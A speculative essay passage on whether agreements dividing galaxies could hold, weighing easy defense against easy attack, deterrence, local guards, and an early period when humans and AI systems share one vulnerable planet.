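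If Wiblin is right, a division would be easy to keep at saturation, since nobody could gain by breaking it. But strong defenses protect whoever holds a galaxy, even if the agreement gave it to someone else. A party whose probes reached another's galaxies first could keep them forever. Easy defense therefore makes an agreement less necessary after settlement but more necessary before it, when a single breach can be permanent. Easy defense also protects owners who use their galaxies for torture, which only a guard inside could prevent.

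If attack is easy, the parties most need an agreement but will find it hardest to keep. Balanced growth fails when one surprise attack can decide the outcome. Deterrence might still work if victims could always strike back, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty tried to ensure, but it would fail once expansion had carried the attacker out of reach. A local guard could stop an attack before it began, but its failure would be much more serious than in a world where defense is easy, because one unguarded galaxy could conquer its neighbors.

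Whether or not attack is easy between mature galaxies, humans and AI systems will start out in a world where it is. Wiblin notes that nearly everything humanity has is on one planet, whose position an enemy could predict far in advance. Rivals on that planet are even less protected from each other because they share computer networks and air. An early division would have to survive this period before distance could help protect anyone's share.
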